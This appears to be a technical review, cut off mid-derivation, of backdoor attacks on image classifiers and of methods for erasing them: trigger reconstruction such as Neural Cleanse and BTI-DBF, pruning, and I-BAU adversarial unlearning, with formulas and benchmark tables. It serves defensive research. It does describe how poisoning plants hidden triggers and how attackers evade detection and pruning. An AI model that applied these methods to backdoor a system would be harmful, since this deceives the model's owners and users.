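# Erasing backdoors from trained neural networks by adversarial neuron perturbation and targeted unlearning

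## Backdoors in trained models and what it means to erase one

A backdoor in a neural network is behaviour that an attacker plants during training and that appears only when an input has a trigger. The trigger may be a pattern, such as a sticker, or a transformation, such as a slight warp of the whole image. On every other input the model works as its owner expects. Attackers have an opportunity to plant backdoors because training is expensive, so many users hire an outside service to train a network, download one from a public repository, or gather training data from sources they cannot check. Erasing a backdoor means changing the trained model's weights so that the trigger stops working while the model keeps its ordinary accuracy. Most research on the problem concerns image classifiers.

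### How poisoned training plants a backdoor

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 for training. An attacker could pick 5,000 training images that do not show airplanes, stamp a white 3×3-pixel square in the lower right corner of each, and change their labels to "airplane". Airplane is the target class, and the share of training images altered, here 10%, is the poisoning rate. Someone then trains a classifier on this data in the usual way. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the average error over all examples, and in the stamped frogs and trucks only the square predicts the label "airplane". The network therefore learns the normal features of each class, but also learns that the square overrides them. If the attacker stamps the same square on a new photograph of a frog, the model will classify it as an airplane.

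Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg first demonstrated the attack in *BadNets* (2017). On handwritten digits, their trigger was a single bright pixel in the corner, and they trained a separate network for each of the 90 pairs of true digit and target digit. Error on clean images was never more than 0.17 percentage points above that of a network trained without a backdoor, and at most 0.09% of triggered images failed to produce the attacker's label. They then poisoned a detector of US traffic signs, using a yellow square the size of a Post-it note as the trigger, and it classified more than 90% of the marked stop signs as speed-limit signs. It made the same mistake, with 95% confidence, on a photograph of a real stop sign with a Post-it note stuck to it. Testing such a model on held-out images does not reveal the backdoor, because none of those images contains the trigger.

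Two other findings from that work shaped later research on repair. In the sign detector, Gu and colleagues found groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer that fired only when the trigger was present. They also found that the backdoor survived further training. When they kept the convolutional layers and retrained the remaining layers from scratch on clean Swedish signs, the new model scored 74.9% on clean images and 61.6% on triggered ones, while a model derived from a clean network dropped only from 72.7% to 70.2%.

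### The attacks that recur

"BadNets" has become the name for any attack that stamps a patch on an image and changes its label. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) introduced Blend, which spreads the trigger over the whole image. Blend replaces an image *x* with α·*k* + (1 − α)·*x*, where *k* is a picture of Hello Kitty or a field of random noise and α sets how strongly *k* shows. In a face-recognition training set of around 600,000 images, 115 blended images were enough for the trigger to work more than 80% of the time.

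Both attacks leave mislabelled images in the training data, such as a frog labelled "airplane", which someone inspecting the data could notice. Clean-label attacks avoid this by altering only images that already belong to the target class. *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption* (Barni, Kallas and Tondi, 2019) describes SIG, which adds faint sinusoidal stripes to such images. SIG needs more poisoned examples, because a network that can already recognise an airplane gains little from the stripes. In the paper's tests on digits, where the signal was a gentle brightness ramp, success fell rapidly once fewer than 20% of the target class carried it. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, 2019) addresses this problem by first distorting the poisoned images so that they are hard to classify but still look right to a person, which pushes the network to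 rely on the trigger. *Narcissus* (2022) describes a clean-label attack that needs fewer poisoned examples, altering just 0.05% of the training set.

Other attackers worked on the trigger itself. *WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) picks one small, smooth warp at random and applies it to every poisoned image. People asked to tell warped images from untouched ones were wrong 28% of the time, compared with less than 8% for each of four older attacks. At first, networks trained this way learned pixel-level artefacts instead of the warp, which made the backdoored networks easy to detect, so Nguyen and Tran added training images with other warps and correct labels. On CIFAR-10, the chosen warp then triggered the backdoor on 99.55% of images, and the model still classified 93.55% of images with other warps correctly.

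In *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, Nguyen and Tran (2020) trained a second network to generate a different trigger for each image. On CIFAR-10, an image's own trigger worked 99.32% of the time, but the model correctly classified 88.16% of images carrying a trigger made for another image. *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020) presents SSBA, which uses steganography to hide a short string in each poisoned image. An encoder network adds the string as faint noise that differs from image to image, and the classifier learns to respond to the string it encodes.

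BadNets, Blend and SIG use a fixed trigger, while Input-Aware and SSBA use input-specific ones. WaNet is hard to classify because it applies the same warp every time, but the resulting pixel changes depend on the image. The distinction matters because many defences look for one pattern that works on every image. Li and colleagues argued that the defences of the time succeeded mostly because attackers had kept to fixed triggers.

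Attacks also differ in which class they make the model predict for triggered images. An all-to-one attack has a single target class. In an all-to-all attack, the trigger shifts each image's predicted class to the one after its true class, so a triggered 3 is classified as a 4 and a triggered 4 as a 5. A defence that looks for one suspicious class assumes a single target, which an all-to-all attack does not have.

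### What the defender has, and how researchers keep score

The defender usually has the model's weights and a clean set, a small collection of trustworthy labelled examples, but does not have the trigger, the target class or the poisoned data. The clean set is far too small to train a good model from scratch. *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models* (Wu and Wang, 2021) mainly uses 500 CIFAR-10 images, while *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2021) starts with 5,000 and goes down to 100. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a review of 183 papers on backdoor defence, found that nearly 60% of the defences start from an already trained model, and it describes a clean set as a standard assumption. It also criticises papers for seldom reporting how a defence affects a model with no backdoor, which matters when the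 defender cannot be sure there is one.

Two numbers describe the outcome. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs that the model classifies correctly. Attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of triggered inputs that it classifies as the attacker intended. Judging a defense requires both. Zeng and colleagues tested training with differential privacy, which adds noise to the updates to limit the influence of any single example. It cut the ASR of the Blend attack to 13.72%, but it also cut clean accuracy to 11.68%, about what random guessing would give.

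Papers disagree about what a perfect ASR would be. Turner and colleagues define it only over images from outside the target class:

ASR = Pr[ *f*(*T*(*x*)) = *y*ₜ | *y* ≠ *y*ₜ ]

Here *f* is the model, *T* adds the trigger, *y* is the true class and *y*ₜ is the target class. Wu and Wang likewise remove target-class images when an attack has one target, so their ideal result is close to zero. Zeng and colleagues accept results near random guessing as good, which they take to be 10% on CIFAR-10 and 2.3% on a set of German traffic signs with 43 classes.

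A well-repaired model classifies images by their content rather than guessing, so 10% is the right floor for the ASR only if the triggered test set contains all ten classes in equal numbers. A tenth of the images are then real airplanes, the target class, and a model unaffected by the square trigger will correctly label them as such. On this test set, an ASR of 12% can mean that about 2% of the other images are still assigned to the target class. If the airplanes are removed, the same 12% would mean that the trigger still works on roughly one image in eight. ASR figures from different papers therefore can't be compared without knowing which images were tested.

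### Fine-tuning and fine-pruning

The simplest repair is to keep training the model on the clean set, usually with a small learning rate. *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) explains why this often works poorly. If the neurons that detect the trigger are inactive on clean images, they contribute nothing to the error on those images, so training doesn't change their weights.

In fine-pruning, the defender first runs clean images through the model and records the average activation of each neuron in the last convolutional layer. The defender then deletes neurons one at a time, starting with the least active, until clean accuracy falls below a set limit, and fine-tunes what is left. In a speech recogniser with a backdoor, fine-tuning alone reduced the attack success rate (ASR) from 77% to 43.5%, while fine-pruning reduced it to 2%. On traffic signs, where any wrong answer counted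 as a success for the attacker, fine-tuning reduced ASR from 99.1% to 92.1%, and fine-pruning reduced it to 28.8%.

Liu and colleagues also built an attack against the pruning step. The attacker prunes the silent neurons first, trains the backdoor into the remaining ones, and then puts the silent neurons back as decoys. A defender who prunes by activation removes the decoys and leaves the backdoor intact. The fine-tuning that follows can still remove the backdoor, because clean images now activate the same neurons. On the speech recogniser, fine-pruning cut this attack's success rate from 78% to zero.

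Both repairs became the standard baselines. The ASR percentages below come from Wu and Wang, who used each method to repair a ResNet-18, a common image network, with 500 clean CIFAR-10 images. CLB is a clean-label attack.

| Attack | No defence | Fine-tuning, learning rate 0.01 | Fine-tuning, learning rate 0.02 | Fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.97 | 11.70 | 2.95 | 5.34 |
| Blend | 100.0 | 47.17 | 10.20 | 65.39 |
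| Input-Aware, one target | 98.49 | 0.99 | 1.70 | 20.73 |
| Input-Aware, all-to-all | 92.88 | 1.36 | 1.83 | 32.36 |
| CLB | 99.94 | 12.51 | 1.17 | 3.40 |
| SIG | 94.26 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| Average loss of clean accuracy, in points | – | 3.53 | 7.04 | 2.00 |

Plain fine-tuning works better here than the argument about silent neurons implies, which suggests that the backdoor in these networks shares weights with ordinary recognition. However, it lowers clean accuracy, and doubling the learning rate doubles the drop. Baseline results also vary between laboratories. Zeng and colleagues used a smaller network, a poisoning rate of 20% and ten times as many clean images, and found that fine-pruning left ASR at about 90% or higher for six of seven single-target triggers, including BadNets (96.66%). A new method's margin over fine-pruning therefore depends heavily on the setting in which the two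 are compared.

### Triggers, adversarial examples and where to search

A triggered input resembles an adversarial example, an input with a small, calculated change that makes a model err. Adversarial examples exploit weaknesses that honestly trained models already have. The attacker studies a finished network and computes a change, usually a separate one for each input. A backdoor attacker corrupts the training and so can choose almost any trigger in advance. Chen and colleagues illustrate the difference with glasses. Earlier researchers had fooled face recognition with adversarial glasses designed for each wearer, whereas a backdoor can respond to an ordinary pair from a shop, whoever wears them.

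Backdoors are harder to distinguish from natural weaknesses in the case of universal perturbations, which are single changes that cause errors on many different inputs. Models without backdoors are also vulnerable to them. A defender who searches a suspect model for one change that causes errors on every input may find the attacker's trigger or a natural weakness unrelated to the attack.

That search is nonetheless one of the two main routes to erasure. A defender who doesn't have the trigger needs a substitute for it, and can look for one in the input or in the network. In input space, the substitute is a change δ that raises the model's error across the clean set. The defender then trains the model until *f*(*x* + δ) = *f*(*x*), as Zeng and colleagues do with I-BAU. Inside the network, the substitute is a set of suspect neurons, which the defender deletes or scales down. Wu and Wang's method,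 ANP, identifies these neurons by making small changes to neurons' weights and biases that increase the model's error, and observing how badly the model fails.

Each approach relies on an assumption that an attacker can try to break. Searching the input works if the changes the defender considers include the true trigger or something close to it, but they may not include a warp or a pattern that differs for each image. Searching the network relies on the backdoor occupying neurons that the model can do without, and Liu and colleagues' decoy attack showed early on that an attacker can place it in neurons the model needs.

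### Three standards of erasure

The weakest standard for erasing a backdoor is a low attack success rate (ASR) on the original trigger. Nearly all papers report this rate, which is convenient to test because the researchers planted the backdoor and know what activates it. But a model can meet this standard and still misclassify triggered inputs. For example, a detector that used to classify a marked stop sign as a speed limit sign has an ASR of zero if it now classifies it as a warning sign. Measuring accuracy on triggered inputs against their true labels would reveal this error.

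Under a stricter standard, the model must also ignore related triggers. The attacker can change the trigger after training, and a defence that stops the trigger at its training strength may fail at a higher one. Barni and colleagues trained one digit classifier with a ramp of strength 30 in 30% of the images of the digit 7. The same ramp then worked on 49% of test images, and a ramp of strength 80 worked on 87%. Chen and colleagues also found that the attack succeeded more often when they blended the pattern in more strongly at test time. Turner and colleagues recommend a faint trigger for the poisoned data and a fully visible one for the attack.

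Attackers can partly control how wide a range of triggers activates a backdoor. Chen and colleagues count it as a flaw if the wrong pair of glasses activates theirs, and WaNet and Input-Aware use extra training images to make near-miss triggers fail. When a backdoor is this narrow, a defender whose reconstructed trigger is slightly off may be training the model not to respond to a pattern that didn't activate the backdoor anyway.

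The most demanding standard for erasure is a model like one that was never poisoned. Gu and colleagues defined the attack in these terms: on triggered inputs, the backdoored network's predictions differ from those of an honestly trained one. Full erasure would remove that difference. The comparison has to be of behaviour rather than individual weights, because two honest training runs with different random starting points also end in different weights. Matching behaviour on current inputs is not quite enough, since a purified model may answer every triggered image correctly and still keep most of the backdoor's mechanism. Researchers check for this with retuning tests, in which they briefly train the model on a few triggered examples and see how fast the backdoor returns.

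## Reconstructing a trigger and training the model to ignore it

A defender who had the trigger could easily repair the model by adding the trigger to clean images, keeping the correct labels, and training a little longer. Researchers use this procedure, called exact purification, as a reference for how well a repair could work. Real defenders don't have the trigger, so they have to search for a substitute. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) introduced the first defence of this kind. Most later methods keep its overall approach but change how the search works.

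### How Neural Cleanse finds a trigger

Neural Cleanse treats a backdoor as a shortcut to the attacker's target class. In an ordinary classifier, a single change that gets every frog, truck and ship labeled "airplane" has to be large, because it must override the real features of nine other classes. In a backdoored model, the attacker's trigger, a small square, is enough. The smallest change that sends all images to the target class is therefore no larger than the trigger, while the smallest change for any other class is usually much larger.

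The defender treats each class in turn as a possible target and stamps a candidate trigger on clean images:

*x*′ = (1 − *m*)·*x* + *m*·*p*

Here *p* is a pattern of colours the size of the image, and *m* is a mask with a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel. Where *m* is 1, the pattern replaces the pixel, and where *m* is 0, the pixel stays as it was. For class *t*, the defender looks for the mask and pattern that minimise

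ℓ(*f*(*x*′), *t*) + λ·‖*m*‖₁

over the clean images. The first term is the cross-entropy loss, which is low when the model confidently assigns *x*′ to class *t*. The second is the sum of the mask's values, roughly the number of pixels the trigger covers, multiplied by a weight λ. Without this penalty, the search could simply cover each image with a picture of the target class. Wang and colleagues adjust λ during the search so that the trigger works on more than 99% of the clean images.

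This produces a trigger for every class, whether or not the model has a backdoor. To find a suspicious one, the defender compares the mask sizes *s* using the median absolute deviation (MAD), the median of their distances from the median. A few extreme values hardly affect it. Each class gets an anomaly index:

|*s*ₜ − median(*s*)| / (1.4826 × MAD)

The constant puts the MAD on the same scale as a standard deviation if the sizes follow a normal distribution. Neural Cleanse flags a class if its index is above 2 and its mask is smaller than the median.

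Suppose the masks for ten classes have sizes 12, 60, 64, 66, 70, 72, 75, 78, 81 and 95. The median is 71 and the median distance from it is 7, so the denominator is about 10.4. The smallest mask has an index of 59/10.4, or 5.7, and the defender flags its class. The largest has an index of 2.3, but the defender ignores it because a backdoor makes a class easier to reach, which shrinks its mask.

Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored models. Four had BadNets backdoors with a white square as the trigger, and two had backdoors from Trojan Attack, which designs the trigger to strongly activate chosen neurons. The highest index was above 3 in all six models and below 2 in their clean counterparts. In two of the face-recognition models, the method also flagged non-target classes, 23 in one model and one in the other.

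### Repair with the reconstructed trigger

To repair a model, Wang and colleagues took 10% of its original training images, excluding any poisoned ones, and stamped the reconstructed trigger on a fifth of them. They kept the correct labels and fine-tuned the model for one pass through this data. For PubFig, a small face dataset, they used all the training images. The table compares the resulting ASR with the ASR after two other repairs, one using only clean images and one using the true trigger. The last column shows the change in clean accuracy after unlearning the reconstructed trigger, and all other figures are percentages.

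| Model | ASR before repair | Clean images only | Reconstructed trigger | True trigger | Accuracy change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.90 | 93.37 | 0.57 | 0.29 | −0.85 |
| Traffic signs | 97.40 | 95.69 | 0.14 | 0.19 | −3.60 |
| YouTube faces | 97.20 | 95.10 | 6.70 | 0.00 | +0.40 |
| PubFig faces | 97.03 | 93.30 | 6.09 | 1.41 | +1.69 |
| Trojan Attack, square | 99.90 | 10.91 | 3.70 | 0.00 | +8.40 |
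| Trojan Attack, watermark | 97.60 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | +7.40 |

In the first four models, which have BadNets backdoors, the reconstructed trigger accounts for almost all of the improvement. The Trojan Attack models are weaker evidence that the trigger helps, since training on clean images alone removed most or all of the backdoor. The clean-image training was also short. Wu and Wang removed most of a BadNets backdoor by fine-tuning on clean images alone, so longer training would probably have narrowed the gap between training with and without the trigger.

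The reconstructed triggers did not match the true ones exactly. On digits, the reconstructed mask had a size of 12, compared with 16 for the attacker's square. For the square Trojan Attack trigger, the mask had a size of 311, compared with 3,481 for the original, and was in a different part of the image. The size penalty removes pixels the backdoor doesn't need, and the model may not have learned the exact pattern.

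Unlearning worked despite this mismatch, but pruning did not. Wang and colleagues also tried deleting the neurons that responded most strongly to the reconstructed trigger. In the square Trojan Attack model, deleting 30% of the neurons in the second-to-last layer reduced the reconstructed trigger's success rate to 10.1%. A defender who tested only that trigger would have thought the repair had mostly worked, but the true trigger still succeeded 87.3% of the time.

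Some backdoors need several rounds of search and unlearning. When Wang and colleagues trained a traffic-sign model with nine squares in different positions, all with the same target class, one round removed only one backdoor. Three rounds brought the ASR of all nine below 5%. The outlier test failed when the square grew beyond 14×14 pixels in a 32×32 image, and when more than eight of the 43 classes were targets, though in the second case the search still found the triggers. With all 43 classes as targets, unlearning every reconstructed trigger cut the average ASR to 2.83%.

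Searching all 1,283 classes of one model for a trigger took 5.2 hours, or 14.6 seconds per class. Stopping most searches early and finishing only the promising ones cut this to 1.3 hours.

### Narrower searches and whole families of triggers

Neural networks have many local minima, so the search finds some trigger for every class even in a clean model. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2019) designed *TABOR* to reduce the resulting false alarms and to avoid triggers that lead to the right class but barely overlap with the attacker's. They found that Neural Cleanse failed almost completely when the trigger's size, shape and position varied, although Wang and colleagues, who introduced it, had reported no trouble with triangular and checkerboard triggers.

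TABOR adds penalties to the objective, based on techniques for explaining a model's decisions and on rules of thumb about triggers. It also replaces mask size with a new measure of trigger quality. However, it is less general, because it covers only geometric shapes and common symbols in a corner of the image. TABOR and Neural Cleanse both assume a localised trigger, so their reconstructions of full-image patterns like that of *Narcissus* tend to be inaccurate.

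DeepInspect does not need a clean dataset. According to *A Survey of Neural Trojan Attacks and Defenses in Deep Learning* (2022), it first works backwards from the model to recover substitute training data. It then trains a conditional generative adversarial network to generate a trigger for any given class, and looks for anomalies among these triggers.

Qiao, Yang and Li (2019) questioned whether recovering one trigger is enough in *Defending Neural Backdoors via Generative Distribution Modeling*. They repeated the search from different random starting points on a CIFAR-10 model with a 3×3 trigger, and found a continuous range of patterns, many of which worked better than the original. The model had generalised from the trigger in its training data. One model trained with a checkerboard trigger also responded to the inverted checkerboard and to patterns in between, so unlearning one pattern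 can leave others working.

Their method, MESA, trains a generator *G* that turns random noise *z* into many different triggers, using the loss

max(0, β − *F*(*G*(*z*))) − α·*H*

*F* is the probability that the model assigns to the target class when images carry the trigger. The first term falls to zero once this probability reaches the threshold β. *H* estimates the entropy of the generator's output, a measure of how varied the triggers are, and α sets its weight. The two terms train the generator to produce as wide a range of working triggers as it can. The defender then fine-tunes the model with correct labels, drawing fresh triggers at each step.

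Qiao and colleagues tested all 51 black-and-white 3×3 triggers, counting rotations, reflections and colour inversions as the same pattern. With β set to 0.9, ASR on the original triggers averaged 3.4% after repair, close to the 2.4% of exact purification, and was 5.9% in the worst case. When the repair used a single reconstructed trigger, ASR ranged from 2.4% to 51.4%. The conditions favoured the defender, who had 8,000 clean images and knew the size of the trigger.

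### Searching the model's features

A mask and a fixed pattern can't describe a trigger such as a change of photographic style. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, therefore put the constraint on the model's features, the activations of an inner layer. They observed that the features of triggered images lie on a hyperplane, meaning that the images share the same values in the directions that represent the trigger, even if they show different things. Their method, FeatureRE, searches for an input change that satisfies this constraint. They reported that it correctly classified 93% of models as clean or backdoored and its repairs reduced ASR to 0.26% on average.

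*UNICORN* (2023) uses a single search procedure to find triggers that attackers define in different spaces, including pixels and features. Like Neural Cleanse, it needs a small clean set and has to search every class.

### BTI-DBF: start from the benign features

With FeatureRE and UNICORN, the defender still tries to describe a backdoor they know nothing about. *Towards Reliable and Efficient Backdoor Trigger Inversion via Decoupling Benign Features* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) instead uses the clean set to find the features that the model needs to classify ordinary images. The remaining features may belong to the backdoor. The paper's method, BTI-DBF, divides the model into convolutional layers *S*ₐ, which compute the features, and fully connected layers *S*ᵦ, which turn features into a class.

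The first step finds a mask *m* over the features, with values between 0 and 1, that minimises

ℓ(*S*ᵦ(*S*ₐ(*x*)·*m*), *y*) − ℓ(*S*ᵦ(*S*ₐ(*x*)·(1 − *m*)), *y*)

The model should classify clean images correctly using only the features that the mask keeps, and incorrectly using only the rest.

In the second step, the defender trains a generator *G* that turns a clean image into a triggered one. It minimises

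‖(*S*ₐ(*x*) − *S*ₐ(*G*(*x*)))·*m*‖ − ‖(*S*ₐ(*x*) − *S*ₐ(*G*(*x*)))·(1 − *m*)‖

while keeping *G*(*x*) within a distance τ of *x*. The generator learns to leave the benign features alone and change the remaining ones as much as possible. Neither step mentions a target class, so the defender doesn't have to search each class, and the method also applies to all-to-all attacks.

The third step updates the model's weights to minimise

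ℓ(*f*(*x*), *y*) + ℓ(*f*(*G*(*x*)), *y*) + ‖*S*ₐ(*x*) − *S*ₐ(*G*(*x*))‖

The first two terms train the model to classify clean and generated images correctly. The third pulls the features of each pair together, so the generator's change has less effect inside the network. The defender repeats the three steps five times, since the updated model may respond to a different trigger. I-BAU also alternates between search and unlearning, but treats them as a minimax problem.

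Xu and colleagues compared the methods on CIFAR-10, giving the defender 5% of the training images, or 2,500. They counted how often each method identified the target class in 50 trials per attack, and also measured ASR after repair. The BppAttack in the table uses a subtle reduction in the number of colours as its trigger. All figures are percentages.

| Attack | Target found: Neural Cleanse | Target found: FeatureRE | Target found: UNICORN | Target found: BTI-DBF | ASR after FeatureRE | ASR after BTI-DBF |
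|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100 | 82 | 100 | 100 | 35.42 | 1.36 |
| Blend | 100 | 92 | 96 | 100 | 40.50 | 7.92 |
| WaNet | 16 | 18 | 86 | 100 | 0.02 | 0.94 |
| Input-Aware | 18 | 22 | 18 | 100 | 0.39 | 1.22 |
| Label-consistent | 100 | 88 | 100 | 100 | 10.49 | 4.51 |
| BppAttack | 16 | 16 | 34 | 98 | 100 | 5.02 |

Neural Cleanse did little better than chance when the pixel changes depended on the image. FeatureRE rarely identified the target of WaNet or Input-Aware, but oddly, its repairs removed both backdoors almost completely. It did much worse on BadNets and Blend, and these tests did not reproduce the low average ASR reported in its own paper.

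BTI-DBF also kept ASR below 10% on traffic signs and on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs. Clean accuracy fell by less than 5 points in every test. Finding a trigger took about 60 seconds on CIFAR-10, less than a twentieth of UNICORN's time. On all-to-all attacks, ASR after repair was between 1.04% and 2.81%.

The result depends on both the feature mask and the repeated rounds. Without the mask, ASR after repair rose to 35.08% for BadNets and 84.44% for BppAttack. With the mask but only one round, ASR was 21.54% for BadNets and 42.31% for BppAttack. Xu and colleagues also designed an attack that trains the backdoor features to classify clean images as well, which should make backdoor and clean features harder to separate. BTI-DBF still reduced that attack's ASR to 0.78%.

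*BAN* (2024) identifies a flaw in the first step. Nothing limits the size of the mask, so the optimisation can lower the loss by moving every value towards 1. The mask then labels all features as benign, which leaves no backdoor features for the second step to change. *BAN* fixes this by constraining the mask. Reconstruction quality also varies by attack. *REFINE* (2025) reports that BTI-DBF recovered the BadNets patch well, but that its version of a Blend trigger looked very different from the original.

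### Correct labels or gradient ascent

Neural Cleanse, MESA and BTI-DBF all train the model to give triggered images their correct labels. They minimise ℓ(*f*(*T̂*(*x*)), *y*), where *T̂* adds the reconstructed trigger to an image *x* with correct label *y*. Another option is gradient ascent on the attacker's target label *y*ₜ, which changes the weights to increase ℓ(*f*(*T̂*(*x*)), *y*ₜ). This makes the model less likely to predict the target label but doesn't train it to predict the correct one.

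The two objectives behave differently from the first step. Suppose a model sees a frog with the trigger and assigns a probability of 0.98 to "airplane", 0.01 to "frog" and 0.01 to "truck". With cross-entropy loss, the pushes on the model's output scores are proportional to these values:

| Objective | Airplane | Frog | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct label | −0.98 | +0.99 | −0.01 |
| Gradient ascent | −0.02 | +0.01 | +0.01 |

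While the model is confident in the attacker's answer, "airplane", correct-label training pushes it strongly towards "frog", but gradient ascent barely changes it. Gradient ascent also raises "frog" and "truck" equally. As the probability of "airplane" falls, the push against it grows towards 1 and stays there, because this loss has no upper limit. The defender has to stop in time or add a loss on clean images to protect ordinary accuracy. The correct-label loss approaches zero as the model learns the right answers, which gives training a natural end point.

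Both objectives can reduce ASR to zero, but only correct-label training directly improves accuracy on triggered images. It requires true labels, while gradient ascent requires the target class. Correct-label training is therefore safer when the defender has flagged the wrong class, because the model only learns to ignore a harmless pattern. When Wang and colleagues unlearned the triggers for classes that Neural Cleanse had flagged by mistake, clean accuracy fell by less than one percentage point.

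### Choosing when to use the reconstruction

A poor reconstruction may be worse than none if the defender bases the whole repair on it. In *LoRA as Oracle*, Arazzi and Nocera (2026) use the size of the reconstructed mask to decide whether to trust the reconstruction. Their method, LoRAcle, relies on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a model's weight matrix *W* and trains only a small addition to it, the product *BA* of two thin matrices.

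LoRAcle first fits a separate adapter for each class and measures how much it changes the weights and how closely that change aligns with them. The model has already learned a shortcut to the target class, so that class should need only a small, well-aligned change. Across four datasets and four architectures, LoRAcle ranked the true target first 86.7% of the time, compared with 35.1% for Neural Cleanse.

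It then runs Neural Cleanse's search on the suspected class and keeps the smallest mask from three attempts. If the mask is compact, as it was in about 71% of settings, the defender stamps the trigger on clean images and trains an adapter with the correct labels. If the mask is large and diffuse, the defender discards it and briefly fine-tunes on clean images. Arazzi and Nocera argue that this works because a trigger spread over the whole image shares many features with ordinary images, so training on clean images changes those features too. Wu and Wang's results cast some doubt on this, since plain fine-tuning worked least well against Blend's full-image trigger.

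When LoRAcle identified the right target, its repairs left an average ASR of 19.9% (median 9.7%) and average clean accuracy of 78.2%. I-BAU reached a lower average ASR of 8.3%, but its clean accuracy was only 54.6%. The comparison is uneven because Arazzi and Nocera could run I-BAU on only two of the four architectures. They also kept the version of each repaired model with the lowest ASR, provided its clean accuracy had fallen by no more than 5 points, whereas a real defender could measure only the success of the reconstructed trigger.

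LoRAcle clearly failed in some cases, which its average doesn't show. In DenseNet, a network whose layers reuse the features of earlier ones, training the adapter reduced the ASR of a BadNets patch only from 100% to 74% on CIFAR-100, and the ASR of WaNet only from 98% to 92% on CIFAR-10. Arazzi and Nocera also tested 48 models with no backdoor. LoRAcle wrongly identified a target class in 12 of them, and the unnecessary repairs reduced clean accuracy by 2.7 points on average and 4.7 at most.

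## Implicit backdoor adversarial unlearning (I-BAU)

Neural Cleanse first finds a trigger, then retrains the model. Zeng and colleagues combined the two steps into a single optimisation problem, in which the trigger keeps changing as the model does. They solve it with implicit backdoor adversarial unlearning (I-BAU).

### One perturbation for every image

The defender has *n* clean images *x*ᵢ with correct labels *y*ᵢ. For a model *f* with weights θ, the average loss after adding the same change δ to every image is

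*H*(δ, θ) = (1/*n*) Σᵢ ℓ(*f*(*x*ᵢ + δ; θ), *y*ᵢ)

I-BAU looks for the weights that solve

min over θ [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ *C* of *H*(δ, θ) ]

The inner maximisation searches for the most damaging change whose Euclidean norm (the square root of the sum of squared changes) is at most *C*. The outer minimisation adjusts the weights until even that change does little harm. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, each between 0 and 1, so the bound of 10 in the main experiments allows a change of 0.18 to every value, or larger changes to fewer values. Adding a white 3×3 square to a black background is a change with a norm of only 5.2.

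Ordinary adversarial training has the same nested form but computes a separate perturbation for each image, whereas I-BAU uses one δ for the whole clean set. A shared perturbation is weaker than one tailored to each image, so a model should lose less accuracy on clean images when trained to resist it.

The inner search raises the loss on the correct label without targeting any particular wrong class. The defender therefore doesn't have to guess the target class, and the same objective applies to all-to-all attacks and models with several triggers. But the search may find a natural universal perturbation instead of the trigger, and training against that perturbation may leave the backdoor untouched.

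Zeng and colleagues describe Neural Cleanse, TABOR and DeepInspect as special cases of their minimax problem, in which the defender solves the inner problem, fixes the result and then solves the outer problem. The structure matches, but the details differ. For example, Neural Cleanse searches each target class separately, and its mask replaces pixels, whereas I-BAU adds to them. More importantly, the worst δ depends on the weights, so a defender who keeps the old δ after training has changed the weights may be training against a pattern that no longer has any effect.

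If the defender could solve the inner problem exactly and the loss stayed near zero, the model would classify every clean image correctly under every permitted change. No practical search can establish this for a deep network, because a low loss at the δ it finds means only that it found no δ with a higher loss.

### Why plain alternation was unstable

The obvious way to solve the problem is to compute a universal perturbation, take a training step on the perturbed images, and repeat. Zeng and colleagues tried this 20 times on a CIFAR-10 model with a BadNets backdoor, using an existing algorithm for universal perturbations. ASR tended to fall, but slowly and erratically, and it varied widely between runs.

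The first of their two reasons is that the existing algorithm computes a perturbation for each image and adds them up, so the perturbations can cancel. If one brightens a pixel and another darkens it, the sum may leave the pixel unchanged.

The other reason is that adversarial training usually treats the perturbation as a constant when it computes the gradient for the weights. Danskin's theorem justifies this when the perturbation is the exact maximiser, but a search of limited length rarely finds it. Zeng and colleagues also object that the theorem requires a convex loss. However, a smooth loss with a unique exact maximiser is enough for the gradient formula, so the unfinished search is the more serious problem.

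### Deriving the hypergradient

Let δ(θ) be the change that the search returns when the weights are θ, and let ψ(θ) = *H*(δ(θ), θ) be the resulting loss. The weights affect ψ directly, and also indirectly by altering the δ that the search returns. The chain rule gives both effects:

∇ψ = ∇₂*H* + (∇δ)ᵀ ∇₁*H*

Here ∇₁*H* is the gradient with respect to δ, and ∇₂*H* is the gradient with respect to the weights. Ordinary backpropagation computes both. The difficult part is ∇δ, which contains the derivative of every component of δ with respect to every weight. For CIFAR-10 images and a ResNet-18 with 11.7 million weights, it would have about 36 billion entries.

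The implicit function theorem offers a way around this. Suppose the search has reached a stationary point, where ∇₁*H*(δ(θ), θ) = 0. If the same holds for all nearby weights, the left-hand side stays at zero as θ changes, so its derivative is also zero:

∇₁²*H* · ∇δ + ∇²₁₂*H* = 0

The matrix ∇₁²*H* is the curvature of the loss in δ, and ∇²₁₂*H* describes how the gradient in δ changes with the weights. If the curvature matrix is invertible, then

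∇δ = −(∇₁²*H*)⁻¹ ∇²₁₂*H*

Substituting this into the chain rule gives the implicit hypergradient, a gradient that accounts for how the solution of an inner problem shifts.

This derivation assumes ∇₁*H* = 0, but the correction term (∇δ)ᵀ∇₁*H* is then zero as well. I-BAU applies the formula where the search stopped, which is usually not a stationary point, so the formula is only an approximation there. Zeng and colleagues defend this by pointing out that second-order optimisation methods tolerate inaccurate curvature. Newton's method provides a more direct justification. The vector −(∇₁²*H*)⁻¹∇₁*H* is the step that Newton's method would take from the current δ towards the optimum. The correction estimates how much the direct gradient ∇₂*H* would change after that step, so I-BAU in effect estimates the gradient that a better search would have given.

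A loss with one weight and one pixel shows the effect:

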